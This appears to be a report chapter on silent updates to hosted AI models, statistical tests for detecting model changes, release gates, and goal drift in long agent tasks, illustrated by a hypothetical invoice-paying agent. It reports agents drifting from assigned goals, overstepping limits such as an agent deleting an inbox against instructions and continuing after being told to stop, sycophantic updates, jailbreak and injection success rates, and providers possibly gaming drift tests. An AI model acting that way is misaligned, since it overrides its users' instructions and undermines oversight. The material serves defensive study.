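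The update passed OpenAI's review. Automated test results were good, and a small group of trial users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the harm, and began to restore the earlier version on Monday. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A similar change in the pump company's model could lead the agent to give way to a supplier who insists a doubtful invoice is urgent. The provider's tests might not catch the change, because they cover only the faults the provider has thought of.

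Anthropic's faults later that year came from its servers. According to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), its software began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests on 5 August 2025 to servers set up for much longer texts, where the answers were worse. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Later requests from the same user tended to go to the same wrong server, so some customers had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing.

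Two more faults began in late August. One made models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other appeared when Anthropic removed a workaround it had added in December 2024 for a mismatch in numerical precision. Parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens as likeliest, and the software sometimes dropped the best candidate. Anthropic believed it had fixed the cause, but removing the workaround exposed a separate error in a shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens.

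Customers had complained since early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month, and its repairs reached the last affected platform on 18 September. Its tests had missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Pinning a snapshot would probably not have protected a customer, because the faults were in the systems that served every version. Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders cannot check that, but these faults show that answers can get worse for weeks unintentionally.

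### What providers let outsiders verify

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, measures what an outsider can learn about such changes. It covers nine providers that sell access to their own models and seven hosts, including Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure. The 29 main questions cover, for example, whether a customer can pin an exact version, whether the provider describes changes in behaviour, and whether a published safety evaluation identifies the version tested. Four further questions apply only to hosts. The nine providers scored from 8 points (Meta) to 23 (OpenAI) out of 37.

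| What an outsider can find | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| A public log of changes or releases | 8 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to confirm that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

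Anthropic is the one provider that names the tested snapshot, but Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit. According to its report on Claude Opus 4.7, the evaluations used the final released version, but some results on dangerous abilities are the highest scores across several internal versions. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking" without identifying the dated snapshot of each.

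Customers cannot verify even an exact model name in an API response, because the provider supplies the name and they cannot check the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind it. If the pump company chose its model for a low attack success rate in a published test, it has to trust the provider to run its agent on the version that was tested. Replicate, one of the hosts, comes closer to a solution by identifying each deployment with a hash of its contents and keeping old versions available, but customers still have to trust it to run the version that the hash identifies.

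Independent testers could supply some of the missing evidence, but six of the nine providers' terms of service restrict benchmarking or the use of their models for competing products. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly. Abraham and Bucknall count the other five because a provider could plausibly apply a clause about competitors to a tester. They want legal protection for benchmarking in the public interest, and they want providers to be required to log changes to prompts, classifiers and routing as well as to weights.

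One person assigned all the scores. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported them but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how closely a second rater would agree. Some counts in the paper's text, including those for the hosts, also conflict with its tables. More importantly, the scorecard measures disclosure, so it can't show how many silent updates occurred. A provider with a low score may rarely change its models.

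### What updates repair, and what a frozen model costs

The reversal that Kirgis and colleagues found was an improvement, so a customer who had frozen the August version would have kept the worse behaviour. Agents depend heavily on tool calls, and DeepSeek's March 2025 update fixed problems with them in earlier versions of V3. Anthropic's repairs in September 2025 were themselves changes made under unchanged model names. Newer models also tend to resist injection better, so a deployer that keeps an older model for consistent behaviour also keeps its weaker defence.

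A provider that finds a new kind of attack has good reason to update its system before every customer has finished testing the change. It may also want to keep the details of a new filter from attackers. It could still publish the date of each change and the part of the system affected, so that deployers would at least know when to test again.

A new version of a model can do better overall and still fail at something the old one did correctly, including a task that matters to one customer. Chishti and colleagues cite research on these failures, called "negative flips". The pump company's June model could be better at reading invoices, writing to suppliers and resisting injection, and still pay in full for 120 valves out of 200.

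Pinning only postpones the problem, because providers retire old versions. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, though Amazon's Bedrock listed it until September. DeepSeek retired V4 Flash on the day it released V4.1 Flash. It had also set a date for ending access to V4 Pro, but kept it available when users asked. A deployer that has skipped several versions then has to adapt to all their changes at once, perhaps at short notice.

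The pump company could avoid providers' updates by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines. Nobody else could then change the weights, precision or system prompt. But the company would have to run the servers and find faults itself, and it might get a model that is much easier to hijack, like the two downloadable ones that did badly in Gray Swan's December comparison.

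## Testing for model changes and deciding when to re-approve an agent

Most deployers will keep using a provider's model, so they need a way to detect unannounced changes. If the pump company had rerun the March test invoices, it would have found the June change within hours, but it also has to tell a real change from the model's ordinary randomness.

### The same tasks on both versions

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple statistic for comparing consecutive versions of a deployed system:

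D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here x is a request of the kind the system handles, g_t(x) is version t's outcome for it, and D is the probability that the next version's outcome is different. For the purchasing agent, the outcomes might be to pay, withhold payment or ask a clerk. If the company runs 500 invoices through both versions and the outcomes differ on 30, it estimates D at 6 per cent.

Abbas and colleagues point out that the new version may differ because it has corrected old mistakes, so the company has to inspect the 30 invoices before it draws a conclusion. D also doesn't capture differences within an outcome. If both versions pay for 120 valves, but one pays 2,520 euros and the other 4,200, D counts that as agreement. The company should therefore include the amount and payee in the outcome, and mark each result as right or wrong.

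D has a noise floor, a level it reaches even when the model has not changed. When Chen and colleagues put 1,506 opinion-poll questions to GPT-3.5, the floor was 2.8 per cent for the March 2023 version and 7.0 per cent for the June version. Between the two versions, 27 per cent of the answers changed, far more than either floor.

The floor can mislead a deployer in both directions. Suppose the old version pays a doubtful invoice with probability p and otherwise asks a clerk, and the new version pays it with probability q. Two runs of the old version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and one run of each version disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). If p and q are both 0.95, both formulas give 9.5 per cent. If p is still 0.95 but the new version always pays, the second formula gives 5 per cent, so D falls below the old version's disagreement with itself even though the model has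 changed.

The deployer can correct for this by running each version twice to measure its floor, then subtracting the average of the two floors from D. With two possible outcomes, the remainder is (p − q)², averaged over the tasks. For the opinion questions, the same subtraction leaves about 22 of the 27 points.

Because the remainder is a square, a complete reversal on a few tasks stands out, but a small change on every task barely affects it. If the probability of an error rose from 2 to 4 per cent on every task, D would exceed its floor by only 0.04 percentage points, so the company has to count errors to detect such a rise.

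### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose the company wants to detect a rise in the error rate from 2 to 4 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants 80 per cent power, which is the probability of detecting the rise if it has really happened. The standard formula for the number of tasks per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent level and 0.84 to the 80 per cent power. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.04, n is about 1,140. The old version would make about 23 errors on that many tasks and the new one about 46.

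| Error rate before | Error rate after | Tasks per version |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.4% | 0.9% | 4,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |

Kaplan gives the third row as an example because published rates of misaligned behaviour in open models are often below 1 per cent. The last row might describe a serious error such as paying a stranger. A company that handles 1,000 invoices a month would need nearly 20 years of invoices to fill the test set. Even if the agent made no such error in 1,140 tasks, by the rule of three the true rate could still be 0.26 per cent, or one invoice in 380.

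Rewording old invoices to get more tasks helps less than it seems to. Kaplan found that a model's answers to six paraphrases of a question were related, which multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. In the worst case, a company that adds tasks this way would need three times as many to get the same precision as it would with unrelated tasks.

Choosing the tasks well helps more. Suppose part deliveries make up 2 per cent of the pump company's invoices, and the new model fails on all of them where the old one handled them correctly. The overall error rate then rises from 2 to 4 per cent, and a random sample needs 1,140 invoices to detect the increase reliably. Testing 30 part deliveries would be enough to reveal the failure. The company should therefore test each costly kind of case separately, including changed bank details, duplicate invoices and orders split across several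 bills. These tests do not help with serious errors that nobody has thought of, so the company depends on the payment limit, the reference monitor and human approval to keep losses from those errors small.

### Comparing outputs without marking them

Marking answers takes time, and many tasks have no single right answer. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the text of the answers instead. The tester sends the same prompts repeatedly to two versions, then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from one model. The test measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token.

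Suppose two answers from the March version match at 20 of 50 positions on average, as do two answers from the June version, but a March answer and a June answer match at only 15. The distance between the versions is 20 + 20 − 2 × 15 = 10. For identical versions it would be about zero. To check whether chance could produce a distance of 10, the tester shuffles all the answers into two new sets, measures the distance again and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a distance that large, the tester concludes that the versions differ.

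With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against models that Gao and colleagues had altered, for example by reducing their numerical precision. They then tested 31 endpoints that nine companies used to serve Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights, some by as much as a different model's would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this in the paper, and their code is public, so others can check the result.

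The test is worse at detecting small changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that its power on smaller models stayed below 20 per cent and was usually close to the 5 per cent that false alarms alone would produce. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model, because hosts run it on different software. A deployer can avoid many of the false alarms these software differences cause by comparing an endpoint with its own earlier answers.

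Chauvin and colleagues, who found the 37 suspected changes, get more information from each reply by using log probabilities. Their December 2025 method works as follows:

1. Send the letter "x" and ask for one token, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens (between 5 and 20 of them, depending on the provider).
2. Repeat this to collect one set of replies from before a given moment and another from after it.
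3. Average each token's log probability within each set. If a token is missing from a reply, use the lowest value in that reply.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all tokens.

If three tokens averaged −0.4, −1.5 and −2.9 before and −0.5, −1.2 and −3.1 after, the differences would be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and the statistic would be 0.2. In their survey of live endpoints, the researchers ignored values up to 1.0.

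One letter is enough because fine-tuning a model or rounding its weights usually changes all of them, which shifts the probabilities for any prompt. In tests on 290 altered versions of five small models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.915 and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670. Running it every hour costs 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with 146 dollars for Model Equality Testing.

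Most endpoints don't return log probabilities, and a provider can make the method harder to use even on those that do. In September 2025 OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the problem for customers without privileged access, and tests its method on fine-tuned models and live services. A one-token test can also miss changes that only affect later text, such as a setting that shortens answers, and would probably miss a new safety classifier that never blocks the letter "x".

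These comparisons don't show whether a change matters to the deployer, so they are most useful as a cheap first check. The pump company could run the one-letter test every hour and rerun its invoices whenever the test detects a change.

### Shifts in disposition

A model can also change in ways that a test set of invoices would not reveal, such as becoming less likely to stop when a clerk tells it to. Kaplan's October 2026 instrument measures what he calls dispositions, which are stable tendencies in how a model behaves. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tests whether the model turns down resources or access that its task does not need. Another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests test whether it refuses. A second model classifies the replies, and drift is the change in the percentage classified as aligned.

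Kaplan first measured the noise by asking every model every question twice. The two runs' results on self-interest showed a statistically significant difference for two of the 40 model versions, about as many as chance would produce. He then calculated the smallest drift that the instrument would detect 80 per cent of the time.

| Model and setting | Self-interest | Acceptance of oversight | Harmful requests |
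|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 points | 5.2–5.7 points | 11.1–14.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 points | 8.6–8.7 points | 21.7–23.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3–10.8 points | 7.6–11.3 points | 19.6–20.5 points |

The test is most precise when a model nearly always gives the aligned answer, because its replies then vary little. Detecting drift half as large takes four times as many questions. Improving the classifier that judges the replies would hardly help, because it accounts for only 2 to 16 per cent of the variability.

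A customer of a hosted model would probably get less precision than the table suggests. When Kaplan ran the same unmodified model on different servers, which a customer cannot choose, its readings varied by up to about 3 points, as much as the best figure in the table. The test also uses chat questions, and Kaplan cites an experiment in which further safety training made a misaligned model look aligned in chat while it still misbehaved as an agent. A deployer should therefore also test dispositions within the agent's own tasks, for instance by having a clerk cancel a payment halfway through.

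### Gates and suspensions

Chishti and colleagues proposed in April 2026 that deployers adopt a new model only after it passes a release gate. The deployer first writes a list of measurable requirements, called a production contract. It then groups its tests by type of risk and blocks the update if any group misses its threshold, even if the overall average is high. In their example of a coding assistant, more than 95 per cent of database code must pass its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and no security test may fail.

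A manual trial of grouped tests used 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Database and authentication functions stayed stable from one model to the next, but structured output often changed, so grouping the tests revealed a weakness in one area. The paper acknowledges that the thresholds were chosen by intuition.

Poorly chosen thresholds can make a gate useless. Suppose the pump company runs 100 invoices and demands a perfect score. An unchanged agent with a 2 per cent error rate would pass only 13 per cent of the time, so staff would soon start overriding the gate. If the company allows up to five errors, an agent whose error rate has doubled to 4 per cent would still pass 79 per cent of the time. Demanding a perfect score makes more sense for a small set of cases that the agent must never get wrong and that the old version handled correctly on every repeated run.

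A gate also requires the deployer to control when the new model arrives. If the deployer uses a model alias, its agent is already running on the new model when the tests start, so the deployer needs a rule for taking the agent out of service.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, July 2026) proposes that when the model behind an agent changes version, a financial institution should immediately suspend the agent, discard the baseline used to monitor it, and repeat the validation. The agent would return only if it passed, with no waiver for the top two of three risk tiers. The institution's software would check the provider's API for new versions hourly for the top tier and daily for the middle one.

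An agent's tier depends on the score 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools. The purchasing agent might get 6 out of 10 for impact and 4 out of 5 for autonomy, because staff see only the exceptions. Its tools would add up to 13, with 5 each for payments and outgoing mail, 2.5 for editing the register and 0.5 for reading records. Its score would be 19.6, which falls in the middle tier, between 15.2 and 28.5.

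Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the framework only in a simulation with 17 invented agents and artificial data, so nobody knows how often real agents would be out of service. DeepSeek's alias moved twice in one week in September 2025, and each move would have sent the invoices back to the clerks. The rule also responds only to visible version changes, so it misses a silent update unless the deployer adds a check like the one-letter test.

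Their simulation monitors drift by comparing an agent's recent written reasoning with a baseline of 500 approved samples. When they set the alarm threshold by comparing two halves of the baseline, about 90 per cent of unchanged top-tier agents triggered false alarms, because the 100 recent samples were noisier than either half. Setting the threshold with the same sample sizes as in live monitoring removed the problem.

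Narayanan and Nagaraj list injection tests as a requirement only for the top tier, and their score does not account for whether an agent reads text from strangers. The purchasing agent does read such text, so the company should repeat its injection tests at every model change, whatever the agent's tier. An attack success rate applies only to the model snapshot tested. Chen and colleagues put 100 sensitive questions to each model inside a well-known jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. GPT-4 answered 78 per cent of them in March 2023 and 31 per cent in June. Over the same months, the share of questions GPT-3.5 answered without the jailbreak rose from 2 to 8 per cent. Even harmless training can weaken a model's refusals. When Kaplan fine-tuned two models on correct medical advice, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points for one and,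 with reasoning off, by 31 points for the other. He had not planned these comparisons and had only 35 requests, so the sizes are uncertain.

The company cannot measure a very low attack success rate itself, because detecting a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent would take about 11,700 attempts on each version. For that it needs published results for the exact model snapshot. But it can find gross failures, since a hundred injected invoices would almost certainly expose an agent that falls for one in ten.

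### What the law counts as a substantial modification

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a substantial modification. It defines this as a change, after a system reaches the market, that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk AI or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 25, a company that makes such a change to somebody else's high-risk system takes on the original developer's legal duties. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but one that pays supplier invoices probably isn't.

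The European Commission's guidelines use computing power as a rough test of whether a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a provider. The modification must take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Abraham and Bucknall object that this test applies mainly to fine-tuning and ignores many changes to the system around the model. Anthropic's instruction to Claude Code to write less, for example, used no training. Abraham and Bucknall also note that related terms, such as "material change", are rarely tied to a measurable change in behaviour.

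They propose three triggers to replace these terms.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a benchmark or in refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | A shift beyond a set threshold in responses to a large set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a system prompt, classifier, routing, tool access, reasoning budget or similar part | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

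The drift trigger would need a threshold above the noise floor, but Abraham and Bucknall do not specify the numbers. The component trigger needs no measurement, because the change itself sets it off. It would have covered both the instruction to write less and the lower reasoning default in Claude Code. The pump company would mostly use the triggers to decide when to run its own tests. A provider's test prompts are unlikely to include part deliveries of valves, so a drift test could miss the change that cost the company money.

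### Whether providers would train to the tests

When a test decides whether a provider has to re-evaluate a model, the provider has a reason to keep that test's results steady while the model's behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this and suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders private ones, which they expect to reduce the problem but not remove it.

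The objection is much weaker against a test for drift than against a fixed public benchmark, because the tester does not need any particular prompts. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code and could detect the change in how it continued Wikipedia articles. Chauvin and colleagues chose the letter "x" arbitrarily as a prompt. An outside tester can therefore draw new prompts every time, so a provider cannot prepare for them. A provider could recognise a routine query such as "x" and return a stored reply, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would hurt the provider more than admitting the update.

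Fresh prompts show that a model changed, but judging whether it became more dangerous still requires tests of particular abilities, which can leak or become outdated. The component trigger's weakness is that it relies on the provider to report its own changes. Using all three makes evasion harder, because a provider that failed to report a change would still have to hide it from testers with new prompts. But testers need permission to run them. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Anthropic's API under a clause on competing products, and benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns, according to press reports cited by Abraham and Bucknall.

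### Pinning a version or taking the update

Pinning a snapshot gives the deployer time to run a gate before the model changes, but until then the agent lacks the new version's improvements, such as better resistance to injection. The pump company could compare the two risks with a rough calculation. Suppose it receives 1,000 invoices a month for 4,200 euros each, 20 of them for part deliveries like the one of 120 valves. If it adopted the June model untested, it would overpay 1,680 euros on each of the 20, or 33,600 euros a month. If it kept the old model, more injections would succeed. Taking the single-attempt rates for Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, 0.5 and 0.2 per cent, as a guide, each injected invoice would cost the company an average of 12.60 euros more with the old model. About 2,700 injected invoices would have to arrive in a month for waiting to cost as much as the untested update.

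The company could recover most overpayments from a known supplier, but probably not money sent to a thief. Even if it recovered 90% of the overpayments, the break-even point would be about 270 injected invoices a month. An injection that changed the supplier register would also divert later payments until somebody noticed, which lowers the break-even point further. For this agent, a few weeks of testing before each update still look worthwhile, but staying on the old model for years does not, because its disadvantage tends to grow with each new version and attackers have longer to practise on it.

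A company can keep using an approved model version only until the provider retires it. Moving to a host that keeps the version for longer can extend that time, but the company would have to test the model again after the move, in case the new host's filters or numerical precision differ.

The pump company could pin a snapshot and begin testing its successor as soon as the provider releases it. For a few weeks, the new model would process copies of incoming invoices without access to the payment system, and staff would inspect every case where the two models' decisions differed. If the new model resisted injection much better, the company could shorten the trial and send more payments to a clerk until it had finished the remaining tests.

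## How an agent departs from its goal during a long task

An agent can depart from its assigned goal during a task even when its model is pinned to a snapshot that the provider can't change. Researchers call this goal drift. A model responds to its whole context, which grows with every step, so an agent that follows its instructions on the first invoice of the day may ignore them on the three-hundredth.

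Suppose the purchasing agent is working through 400 invoices, and a finance manager keeps telling it that suppliers are complaining about late payment. The agent accepts invoice 20 without a delivery record because the supplier is usually reliable. By invoice 200, its context contains dozens of such exceptions, and a model tends to continue patterns in its context. By then, the harness may also have shortened the context and dropped the instruction about delivery records. If the agent has noted in its memory that this supplier needs no checking, the error will carry over to the next day's invoices.

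### A simulated fund manager

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested drift by putting models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. At each step, which represented a quarter of a year, the agent bought and sold shares. Each share suited only one goal, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was pursuing. News articles and emails from stakeholders pressed it towards the other goal but never ordered it to change.

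All four models, which dated from 2024, drifted to some degree. When the system prompt stated only the profit goal, their final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, where 1 is complete drift. Drift fell significantly when the prompt added that profit was the agent's sole goal and that it should ignore emissions. Each result was an average over 20 random seeds, which determined the messages the agent received.

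In a harder test, the agent first had to pursue the other goal in order to achieve its own, then switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. The models were worse at selling the shares they no longer needed than at buying the right new ones.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. They then restored the phase but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift increased with the number of these replies. The researchers call this only suggestive evidence that models copy the pattern of earlier replies, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

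### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment on newer models in March 2026. They measured drift at step t as

GD_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned budget − misaligned budget) / total budget

If an agent has invested 70 per cent of its budget in shares that suit its goal and 30 per cent in shares that don't, GD_t is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.3. When the whole budget is invested, the score equals the misaligned share. Cash counts as half misaligned, so 60 per cent in aligned shares and 40 per cent in cash gives 0.2. The score describes one moment, so it goes back to zero if the agent returns to its goal. Arike and colleagues scored a whole run by comparing it with a run without pressure.

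GPT-4o mini drifted again, but all the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. Menon and colleagues then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had it continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered. In another version of the test, where the goal changed after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift.

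A deployer that upgrades its model halfway through a task therefore can't assume that the new model will correct the old one's mistakes. If the pump company replaces its model but keeps the agent's history, every exception in that history becomes part of the new model's context.

OpenAI trains models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks their sources of instructions. In tests by Menon and colleagues, how well a model followed this hierarchy was a poor predictor of its resistance to drift. They measured hierarchy-following by having a user message contradict the goal in the system prompt. Both GPT-5 models obeyed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3 came next, although it had drifted readily, whereas the Gemini models mostly obeyed the user but resisted drift better than Qwen3 in several tests.

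These results come from ten seeds per condition in a simulation with only two goals, and the newest models tested date from 2025. The size of the effect also depends on the task. In a second simulation, with five seeds, agents ordered an emergency room queue and had to put insured patients first, but faced pressure from administrators' messages and patient deaths to go by medical need. Most models that continued from a record of drifted behavior recovered, and only Qwen3 kept notable drift. The researchers suspect that the trading task causes more drift because it offers more tools and choices.

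### Instructions lost when the context is shortened

Studies from later in 2026 tested newer models for a different cause of drift, the loss of instructions during compaction. When the context nears its limit, the harness usually asks a model to summarize it and continues from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each later compaction works on the previous summary, so it can only discard more information.

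Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran agents on programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Cheating began before the first summary, so the lost rules cannot explain why it started in these runs.

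The same study examined 269 constraints that users gave coding agents in 44 real sessions. Summaries lost 6 per cent of the requirements about what to build, but 36 per cent of the instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can reread its files to find out what it was building, but a user's prohibition may exist only in the conversation. Compaction frequency had little effect on Opus 4.6's and GPT-5.4's task scores, so a deployer that tracks only completed work could miss these losses.

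Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how agents behave after their context is compacted into a summary. Seven models received requests that broke a stated rule, such as a purchase above a spending limit. With the full context, none of them ever complied with the requests. After one compaction, they complied 30 per cent of the time. They never broke the rule when the summary kept it, but broke it 38 per cent of the time when the summary omitted it. Violations of company-specific rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety rules, which models learn in training. Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short, which makes them more likely to omit rules.

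The effect also depended on where the rule was stored, as Chen found in a test with three models and five company rules.

| Where the rule was | Rise in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt, which the harness preserved | 0 points |
| User's instruction | 50 points |
| Agent's memory | 45 points |
| Tool output | 33 points |

The pump company's standing rules are fairly safe from being lost if they are in the system prompt and the harness leaves it intact. An instruction a clerk gives during the day, such as "hold all payments to this supplier until further notice", is much easier to lose.

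### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost email in what looks like a case of this kind. According to Tom's Hardware, Yue asked OpenClaw, an agent running on a computer at home, to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting the inbox anyway. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes screenshots in which it continues after Yue tells it to stop, and Yue had to run to the computer to shut it down.

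The agent had behaved well when Yue tried it on a small test inbox. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, Yue believes the larger volume of mail in the real inbox triggered compaction. This is Yue's own explanation, not the finding of an independent investigation. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after new orders to stop.

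A later experiment showed that this explanation is plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox task and the same kind of instruction. The agent made no unapproved deletions in 100 sessions before compaction, but made them in 30 sessions afterwards. Compaction had removed the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with unapproved deletions.

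Yue's test inbox was probably too small to reveal the problem. The pump company could make the same mistake by testing its agent on a few invoices at a time and then giving it a backlog of 400. Its test set should include sessions long enough to trigger several compactions, with the costly cases near the end.

### Memory and the "Agent Drift" projection

Starting a new session clears an agent's context but not its stored memory. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent that accumulates memory is not the same system from one week to the next, even if nobody declares a change. The evidence from its approval tests therefore gradually becomes outdated without any update from the provider.

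Nobody has good field measurements of how fast agents depart from their goals. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) projects a 42 per cent fall in task success, from 87.3 to 50.6 per cent, but the projection comes from 847 simulated workflows, with behaviour modelled on GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models.

The comparison is also partly circular, because Rath sorted the simulated systems into drifted and stable ones using an index that includes the rate of human intervention and the agreement between agents, then reported that drifted systems needed more intervention and had more conflicts. The simulation is useful for choosing what to monitor, but its percentages are not a sound basis for estimating a deployer's losses.

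### Which remedies work

Writing the goal and its limits down is the cheapest remedy. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a small Hong Kong asset manager whose agent emailed clients while a manager repeatedly asked it to reach more people. When the system prompt listed who was eligible, the agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. When the prompt described the job only vaguely, it did so in 13 of 15. (The abstract gives 2 of 15 for the explicit prompt, which is the result for three messages from the manager instead of six.)

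Even with the explicit prompt, the agent searched for ineligible people in every run, though it usually didn't write to them. This early sign would not have appeared in a log of completed actions. So the pump company could monitor the records its agent looks up as well as the invoices it pays.

Reminders help when agents lose instructions. When Wang and colleagues repeated the inbox instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. They also used separate software to extract users' constraints and add them to each summary, which preserved more than 90 per cent of the constraints. Chen's version, which restores the exact text of each rule after every compaction, eliminated violations in the main test using about 47 tokens. But a message posing as an updated company policy still led agents to break these rules in 17 per cent of trials.

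Starting an agent in a fresh context removes the record it would otherwise imitate. The inheritance experiments suggest that this should work, but there is little direct evidence. Rath tested resets only in simulation, and Salle and colleagues left the use of separate agents with fresh contexts to future work. The method suits the purchasing agent because it can handle most invoices in separate sessions. It would then need another way to detect that a supplier had split one order across several invoices.

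*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a more elaborate remedy in which a separately trained agent watches the working agents and steers them back when they drift. The supervisor is also a model, so it can make mistakes.

Compaction can't remove a rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model. The agent made no unlawful contact in 15 runs with Voroshilov's full set of controls, which included limits on the contacts it could retrieve and a check before each action. With so few runs, the true rate of unlawful contact could be as high as 18 per cent, but there is a clear reason to expect a fixed check on recipients to work.

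### Drift or good judgement

Drift scores count any departure from an agent's instructions, even a justified one. In the emergency-room simulation, an agent that moves a dying patient ahead of an insured one counts as drifting. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), Saebo, Gibson and colleagues gave three coding agents instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, such as to write passwords into the code, and placed comments in the files arguing against those instructions. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often abandoned such instructions but rarely abandoned ones that favoured security or privacy.

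The agents were responding to comments that anyone able to edit the files could have written, so an attacker could invent a security concern to make them depart from their instructions, even though many engineers would approve of refusing to put passwords in code. Some apparent drift may also have been a simple failure to follow instructions. GPT-5 mini broke some instructions without any pressure, and a second model that looked for deliberate violations mostly found none.

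Knowing that an agent's behaviour changed is less useful to a deployer than knowing whether someone with authority changed its instructions, and whether the agent asked before departing from them. If the purchasing agent starts paying one supplier early because the head of purchasing told it to, it has adapted, but if it does so because the supplier complained thirty times, it has drifted, even if early payment is sensible. As with an injected invoice, the deployer could see the difference only in the text the agent read, not in the payment log.

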